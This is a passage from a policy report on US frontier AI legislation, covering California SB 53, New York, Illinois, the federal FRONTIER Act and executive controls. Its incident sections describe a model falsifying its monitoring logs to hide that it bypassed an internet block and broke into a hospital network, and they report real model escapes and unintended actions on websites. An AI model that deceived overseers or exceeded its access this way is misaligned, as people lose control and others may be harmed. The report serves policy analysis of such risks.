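|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency: safety, security and testing | Publish practices and test results | Large developers must do so | Adopted |
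| Transparency: training data and how people use models | Publish more about both | Not covered | Omitted |
| Incident reporting | Start narrow; compulsory for developers, voluntary for the public | The same | Adopted |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting contractors, and warnings about dangers that break no law | Covers such dangers, but only for employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
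| Third-party assessment | Independent testing, with legal protection for outside researchers | Developers describe how they use outsiders; no protection for researchers | Weakened |
| Thresholds | Do not rely on computing power alone or on ordinary measures of company size; keep them up to date | Computing power plus revenue; yearly review | Partly adopted |

The weakening of third-party assessment matters most. The group had argued that outsiders also need to test models, because transparency can reveal only what the developer knows. SB 53 requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

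The legislature based the act's thresholds on computing power and revenue, two measures that the group had criticised. Computing power is a poor guide to how many people use a model, and revenue may miss a small company with a dangerous one. Together, though, they are easy to apply, and a developer can usually tell in advance whether the law covers it. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 also applies to the law he signed, because it puts its heaviest duties on the biggest companies with the most expensive models. In the act, the legislature acknowledges that smaller developers may later pose serious risks that may require separate legislation.

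### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

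Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, by the time it releases the model. A large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also:

- publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days
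- summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months.

Developers write their own frameworks under the act, which sets no minimum standard of safety. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its framework or misleads the public about it. The Securities Act of 1933 took the same approach to share sales.

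The incident reporting provision is also narrow. It requires a developer to report a theft of its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, only if the theft leads to death or injury. The same condition applies if a developer loses control of a model. The one important exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

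The act took effect on 1 January 2026, but the public has not yet seen an official account of what developers have reported. Starting 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of incidents without naming companies, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. By that date, the Department of Technology must also advise the legislature on whether to update the act's thresholds, which the department cannot change itself.

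### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that this version would have barred developers from releasing models they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Willkie (2025) gives the maximum penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

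Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators had agreed to amend it. In her signing memo, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* found that the framework and transparency report requirements had become identical to California's.

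The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still goes further than SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and can write rules, including ones that require more reporting. Large developers will pay for that office, much as the oil spill commissioners wanted drilling companies to pay for their regulators. However, the New York text has no whistleblower provisions.

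New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the act gives officials no power to reject it because they consider a model dangerous. A developer that does not file can be liable for $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million.

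Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law based on the other two. Dougherty (2026) reported that legislators estimated the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has New York's 72-hour deadline and a similar disclosure statement, which developers must renew every year. Its whistleblower protections closely resemble California's.

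The Illinois act's main addition is an independent audit. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the act's transparency rules, which include following the company's own framework. The company must publish a redacted version of the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

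The audit fills part of the gap that SB 53 left in third-party assessment. But the auditor checks only whether the company has kept its promises, not whether those promises would make a model safe, and a bad report does not stop a release. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids either to have a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year may still be reluctant to write a harsh report.

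The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027, so officials cannot yet enforce them. Illinois developers have another year before they must publish a framework. Federal law could preempt the duties in all three states.

### One incident in three states

Suppose a developer had revenue of $600 million in 2026 and operates a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that a copy of the model working inside the company has falsified the logs used to monitor it. It did so to hide that it had bypassed a block on internet access. The model was doing ordinary work rather than being tested, and it has injured nobody.

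The company's lawyers must first decide whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If they conclude straight away that it does, the deception is a critical safety incident under all three laws.

| State | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days: 16 March |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on 4 March |
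| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on 4 March |

The reports can be short. The company has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it in plain language. The California and New York reporting forms must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use, as it did here. If the company learns more later, it may amend its reports.

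Suppose the engineers also find that the model has broken into a hospital's network and could switch off equipment. This poses an imminent risk of death, so all three laws require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The company would probably still have to file the ordinary reports.

If the company missed all three ordinary deadlines, and these were its first violations, the maximum penalties would total $3 million, or 0.5% of its revenue. A developer with $400 million in revenue would have the same duty to report, but the civil penalties for not reporting apply only to large developers.

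The lawyers might instead decide that the deception did not raise the risk enough to count. The company would then report nothing, and officials would probably not find out unless an employee told them. A hospital would face a similar judgement under the federal cyber reporting act, but frontier developers have even fewer past incidents to compare with their own.

### Why California acted within months

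California had no mass-casualty AI disaster between the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 and the signing of SB 53 a year later. The governor was the same, Democrats still controlled both chambers, and Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. One-party control made it easier to pass a bill, but SB 1047 was vetoed under the same control, so it cannot explain the change. Party control seems to have mattered even less in Illinois, where the bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk.

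The earlier bill helped because legislators had already argued over liability, safety plans and a new regulator in 2024. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, lists Encode (then called Encode Justice in 2024) and Economic Security California Action among the bill's three sponsors. Both had supported SB 1047. In a joint statement with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they presented the veto as a setback but promised to keep working on legislation. The Assembly amended SB 53 to include the new transparency act on 5 September 2025, and Newsom signed the bill 24 days later. The bill's path fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

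The governor's role was just as important. In 2024 he vetoed the bill. By convening the working group, he gave legislators a way to learn what he might accept. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports that they drafted SB 53 in line with the group's report. A second veto would have meant rejecting a bill based on his own experts' advice. President Bush was in a similar position after the Robb-Silberman report.

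Legislators also asked for less in SB 53 than in SB 1047. SB 53 omits the earlier bill's Board of Frontier Models, shutdown requirement and new liability for harm. It uses an existing emergency office, and its heaviest duties apply only to a handful of rich companies. The act states that the major developers had already adopted published safety frameworks as an industry practice, so complying probably cost them little.

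California had both an expert report and a weaker bill, so it is hard to tell how much each helped the law pass. New York allows a rough comparison. Legislators there introduced their bill in March 2025, before the California group had finished its report, and Hochul signed it only after they agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. This suggests that milder duties were a large part of why the bills became law. The California report still influenced New York indirectly, because it had shaped SB 53, which Hochul wanted to match.

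### Did the companies get laws they could already meet?

Critics say the companies shaped these laws to fit what they were already doing. A good deal of evidence supports part of this claim. Under SB 53, a developer can redact trade secrets and can meet the transparency report requirement with a system card, the document that leading companies already published when they released a model. New York dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but it and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

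The evidence that companies caused these changes is weaker. Industry sent many of the comments on the working group's draft, but the group did not say which company asked for what. Hochul said she objected to the New York bill because it was vague. The ban she removed would have depended on the developer's own judgement of its model, so removing it may have mattered less than it appears.

Supporters of the laws can reply that making a voluntary practice compulsory is a real change. A company can quietly drop a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead, but under SB 53 it must publish the change, give its reasons and follow whatever framework is in force. The legislature also found that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, so those developers must do more to comply than the companies with the best records. Industry support doesn't prove that a law is weak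 either, since British offshore operators had asked for much of the costly regime that followed Piper Alpha.

Illinois is the supporters' best case. It requires annual audits that go beyond what California and New York require, and Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that industry trade groups opposed the bill even though OpenAI backed it. According to Particle News, the groups objected over liability, standards and the effect on open-source work, in which developers release models for others to run and modify.

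However, the critics are right about the main weakness, which is that a developer can lawfully replace its own framework with a looser one as long as it explains why within 30 days. An Illinois auditor would then check the developer's compliance with the looser version.

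## Congress and the White House on frontier AI

Licensing was one of the first proposals Congress heard for regulating frontier AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke a licence. That September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework for an independent body to license the developers of advanced general-purpose models, but Congress did not enact it.

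The two senators proposed a weaker requirement in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have required developers to have advanced models tested by the Department of Energy before release, but the models would not have had to pass. That bill did not become law either. The leading House bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would require a licence only for some of the auditors who check the developers.

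### From one large draft to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on 4 June 2026. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that it also covered the workforce, cybersecurity, research and international cooperation. Its frontier provisions resembled the state laws, but it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models.

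Two technology trade groups supported the draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, criticised its limit on state laws. The Democrats who led a House group on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

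A bill this broad would also have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The sponsors therefore split it into separate bills, each for the committee that covered its subject. The House Science Committee approved its share over the summer, but none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process frustratingly slow.

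After the draft was split, its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House still referred the bill to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science.

The sponsors had changed much of the bill since June. Public Knowledge, which had criticised the draft, now backed the bill, and Trahan said such criticism had made it stronger, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. In November she announced further changes of her own.

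| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | None reported |
| Licensed auditors | Report every six months on all large developers | Report at least every six months, on the largest developers only | Audits would also cover AI that helps to build new AI |
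| Federal office | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | None reported |
| State laws | No regulation of model development for three years | No new duties in three subjects, with no end date | Stricter state laws would survive |
| Expiry | Transparency and audit rules lapse after three years | None | None reported |

The June draft also included whistleblower protections (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026), but the July bill has none.

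### Who is covered and what they must do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

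The federal bill's spending test changes which companies count as large. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the bill, but it is too small for California's heavier duties, which start at $500 million in yearly revenue. An older company that had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $400 million on AI over three years would be large in California but in the lowest federal tier.

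Within a year of enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large developer would have to:

- register with the Under Secretary by filing its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and paying a fee
- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the framework.

Registration here works much as it does in New York, and officials cannot refuse to register a developer whose model they consider dangerous. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

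The bill's framework rules are stricter than the states'. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements, whereas California lets developers decide how demanding their frameworks should be. A developer could still loosen its framework and explain why within 30 days, but only down to the federal minimum. The protection this offers would depend on those requirements, because the bill lists the topics a framework must cover but says little about how safe a model must be.

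All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model, as the states require, and report critical safety incidents by New York's deadlines. The federal definition of an incident is broader than California's, because a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt.

Most violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation. A report filed ten days late could cost $10 million, compared with $3 million for a first failure to meet all three state deadlines. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the incident reports and could sue if the federal government had not.

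The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the act to cover them.

### Licences for the auditors

Very large developers would have to hire a second kind of auditor, a private independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The yearly auditor would check only whether a company has kept its promises, as an Illinois auditor does. The verification organisation would judge whether those promises and the company's safety measures are good enough.

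The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The test will be hard to apply, because an auditor would have to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance that the model helps somebody make a biological weapon. The bill does not say how to do this, so each organisation would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, and would get the licence only if the Under Secretary found them adequate.

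The auditor could see unredacted documents and question staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so that the company could not hide unfavorable findings. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would address any problems, and the auditor would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. By the thirtieth day, the company would have to send the auditor's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

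A company that withheld documents or failed to reply would face daily penalties. But the bill does not expressly require companies to carry out the auditor's recommendations. It lets the Under Secretary decide by rule when corrective action is mandatory.

The licence would therefore give the government control over the auditor, but the developer would not need anyone's permission to train or release a model. The Under Secretary could refuse a licence to an organisation too close to the AI industry. The rules would also have to provide for revoking an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored it.

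Officials could stop a model only through an emergency order. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately could lead to ten years in prison. This is a strong power, but officials, unlike a licensing authority, would have to find a danger first and defend the finding at a hearing if the company asked for one.

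Each developer would choose its own auditor, which raises the same doubt as in Illinois about how strict the auditors would be. The bill tries to limit this problem with rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office on whether the auditors are independent. A second concern is that the bill protects auditors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Few firms might become auditors without that protection, but it would make the threat of losing their licence the main reason to be careful.

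Auditing would also start late. If a president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 August and the developers' frameworks on 1 March 2028. A very large developer would have a year to hire a verification organisation after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work. If that licence were granted in March 2028, the first report might not appear until September 2029. CISA's record with its cyber reporting rule suggests that these dates could slip.

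### The dispute over state laws

Technology companies have wanted a federal law mainly because it could replace a growing number of state ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The figure depends on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

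Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump tried to act without Congress by issuing an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

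Political pressure has worked better than these legal theories. In February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it categorically opposed another Republican's frontier AI bill, which was much like California's. A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. They could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

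But the clause covers all AI developers, while the federal duties depend on the developer's tier. The older company with $600 million in revenue would no longer have to publish a safety framework in California, and no federal rule would require one instead. The company would still have to report incidents and publish basic information about new models.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed fixing this with floor preemption, under which stricter state laws remain in force. The federal 72-hour deadline would then replace California's 15-day deadline for most incident reports, but a state could still require reports within 48 hours. If a state set a 24-hour deadline but counted fewer events as incidents, someone, probably a judge, would have to decide whether its law was stricter overall.

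Floor preemption addresses most of the states' complaints but takes away much of what companies hoped to gain, since they would have a new federal law and still have to track fifty legislatures. The bill may also lose its Republican sponsor over the change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. By 29 November, Trahan had published a summary of the new version but not its full text.

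### Narrower and stronger alternatives

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require much less. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, limited the bill to incident reporting. It would not require audits or published frameworks, and it would not broadly preempt state AI laws. The commerce secretary would decide which models were capable enough to cover, and their developers would have seven days to report incidents.

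Its definition of what to report is unusually wide. It covers a model's attempts to evade human control and dangerous abilities that nobody has yet misused, such as quickly finding flaws in important software. It also covers near misses, so a developer would have to file a report even if only a network fault unrelated to its safeguards stopped a model from breaking into a hospital's computer systems. The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted oil companies to report near misses for the same reason, because they show where the next accident may come from.

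The bill also protects companies that report, much as CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting act, does. Failing to report could cost up to $2 million a day. A single duty with strong protections should be easier to pass than the FRONTIER Act, but it would require companies to report dangers without requiring anyone to reduce them. The bill also leaves the thresholds to the Commerce Department, and CISA's experience suggests companies would contest them for years.

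Other members of Congress want more power over developers. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed renewable federal charters, which would come close to licensing if officials could refuse to renew them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown in certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed.

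### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an outline for federal legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Outsiders would test the model, and the government could block it if they found it unsafe. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one. It would also have to meet safety thresholds before making its models more capable.

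The outline is much closer to licensing than the FRONTIER Act is. The government, or testers it licensed, would test models, and officials could stop a model before release, or even before training, without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. The outline may still fall short of licensing, because it would let the government block a model but does not clearly require a permit for every one.

Critics accuse him of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of this since at least October 2025. In August 2026 he attacked a related idea, a body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, as a "DMV for AI". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would queue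 for tests, as drivers do at a motor vehicle office, while China moved ahead. Axios reported in December that he had also called the November plan regulatory capture.

The Hot Air column *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside testers would come from a small network of safety organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so the company's friends would judge its competitors.

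Anthropic would gain if a law slowed its rivals more than itself, and a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. But a company seeking protection would be less likely to ask for some parts of the plan than for their opposite. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the federal rules. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though it plans to try a waiting period of 14 days on itself, far shorter than the one it wants in law.

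The point about testers is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The field of AI safety testing is small, and a tester who relies on one developer's money or goodwill should not judge that developer or its rivals. The FRONTIER Act's independence test for auditors is one way to address this, if officials apply it strictly.

Amodei's plan has pleased few people in Congress so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for it outside Anthropic. Casar criticised the plan, saying that Congress had to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

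### Testing before release, without a statute

While Congress debated, the executive branch began to influence when companies could release their models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

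Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both from public access. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but limited it to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Altman publicly called it bad news. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. By early August officials had reportedly finished the voluntary framework, but they did not publish it.

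The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did. In its view, OpenAI could not treat the government's request as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified, but objects that the president decides in secret, under no published standard, and could favour a company he likes or punish one he doesn't. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court at the time.

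The term "de facto licensing" fits the release of GPT-5.6 quite well, since the company held back the model until officials agreed to its release, but it describes the whole system less well. No law makes it illegal to release a model without approval, and the argument rests on two companies over a few weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended both sets of restrictions within weeks. That informality supports the complaint about secrecy, however, because a licensing statute would normally tell a company what it had to do and how to appeal.

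The administration still publicly favors voluntary arrangements. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of industry commitments, alongside the framework for government cybersecurity evaluations. Yet the White House held back two of the country's most advanced models within a few months of telling Utah not to require safety plans from developers.

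The FRONTIER Act would limit some of this discretion. The commerce secretary would have to notify Congress of an emergency order within three days and publish any final order, and the company could ask for a hearing and then go to court. The act would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a president could cite some other reason for restricting a model. The Commerce Department justified the June export controls on national security grounds, and its lawyers would probably argue that the act did not cover such controls.

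### The July and October incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a testing environment and reached systems it was not supposed to access. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced their bill the same week. In the launch statement from Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, cited the escape as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret.

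The sponsors had published their draft bill seven weeks before the incident, which then gave them a much better argument for it, as Birkland's work on focusing events would predict. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) nevertheless found that people were mostly treating the escape as a mistake to learn from that required no new laws. By September, 107 House Democrats were asking the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. One of them, Sam Liccardo of California, complained that Congress was again waiting for documented harm, as it had with social media.

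In October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by federal agencies, during tests and internal use. Democrats and outside groups now want to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting. The incidents did not cause mass casualties, so they created more pressure for disclosure and control of runaway systems than for licensing.

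Voters also had worries about AI unrelated to the incidents. In one November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, which suggests that they cared at least as much about electricity bills and land use as about escaped models. The new majority has a mandate to act on AI, but not clearly to pass the FRONTIER Act.

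Nobody seems to have appointed a crisis commission to investigate the July or October incidents. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds support an Economy of the Future Commission Act, but that commission would study how Congress could help workers as AI changes the job market. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, despite its name, is made up of serving members of Congress. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents and inform Congress. Its members can introduce bills, an advantage over a commission, but a caucus cannot compel a company to hand over records.

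### Where the bills could stop in 2027

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the sponsors could recombine the separate bills for a floor vote in December. By mid-November the act had eleven cosponsors from both parties. None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed before the new Congress meets in January.

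The first obstacle is divided committee jurisdiction, which also helped stop the offshore drilling bills after 2010. Two committees already share the FRONTIER Act, and more could claim jurisdiction over a recombined package. House Democrats could create a select panel to consolidate work on AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled one out in October. But Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not stated a position.

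After the change of party control, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, so Trahan could pass her version there without Obernolte. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats, four short of the number usually needed to end debate, and floor preemption gives Republicans who want a single national standard a reason to withhold those four votes. Restoring the July version of the clause might win them over but could lose Democrats whose states have stricter laws or want to write them.

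President Trump could also veto the resulting bill, and Democrats alone would be well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override him. He has argued that strict rules could slow the United States and let China catch up. His administration held back two models in June, so he does not object to all control over developers, but he may object more to a law that limits how he uses that control.

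## How far the older cases apply to frontier AI developers

The FRONTIER Act could stall for the same reasons the offshore drilling bills did, but AI differs from oil, water and banking in ways that affect which recommendations are likely to work. Six conditions strongly influenced the outcomes of the earlier cases: whether a visible disaster had occurred, whether a regulator already had the necessary powers, whether experts agreed on a safety standard, how many firms the law would cover, what those firms wanted, and how fast their technology changed compared with the law.

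### How frontier AI compares on the first five conditions

No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha or Grenfell. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) finds no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion in the incidents that leading laboratories have disclosed. The closest earlier case is the rescue of LTCM, where the feared harm never fully occurred and Congress took nearly twelve years to act. The AI equivalent is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told both the European Union's AI regulators and the public about the incident, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

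Frontier AI legislation has better prospects than hedge fund legislation had in 1998, because many voters are already worried about AI. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. But this concern has not persuaded everyone whose agreement a bill needs. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that in September President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

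After Piper Alpha, Britain could give offshore safety to the HSE, which had both inspectors and a broad statute. No American agency has both for AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from five leading developers before release, according to the think tank CSIS's report *Toward a Federal Framework*. Those agreements are voluntary. The department can restrict a model through export controls, as it did in June, but Congress wrote those powers for trade. The SEC was in a similar position when it used a 1940 statute to require hedge fund managers to register, and it lost in court. The government's position on frontier AI is slightly weaker, because the SEC already regulated investment advisers.

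The lack of an agreed safety standard is a bigger problem. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed test even for a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The closest case is Ontario's waterworks, where officials took about four years to get a standard for operators. Their task was easier because some towns already met an international management standard and the purpose of a waterworks was clear. A general model has no single use that a test could imitate in the way a crash test imitates common road accidents. A safety case would avoid some of this difficulty, but only if officials could judge the developer's argument.

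Frontier AI has a large advantage over the older cases in that there are fewer organizations to regulate. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, whereas the hedge fund bill of 2000 covered about 25 funds and Ontario's first group alone included 24 municipalities. That number may rise, because developers keep finding ways to match large models with smaller, cheaper ones, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*.

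The industry's position falls between that of the British offshore operators, who asked for formal safety assessments, and that of the American drillers, who resisted new rules. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported slowing AI development, but they do not agree on a law. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, developers would have to submit models for testing before release, but the testers could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline.

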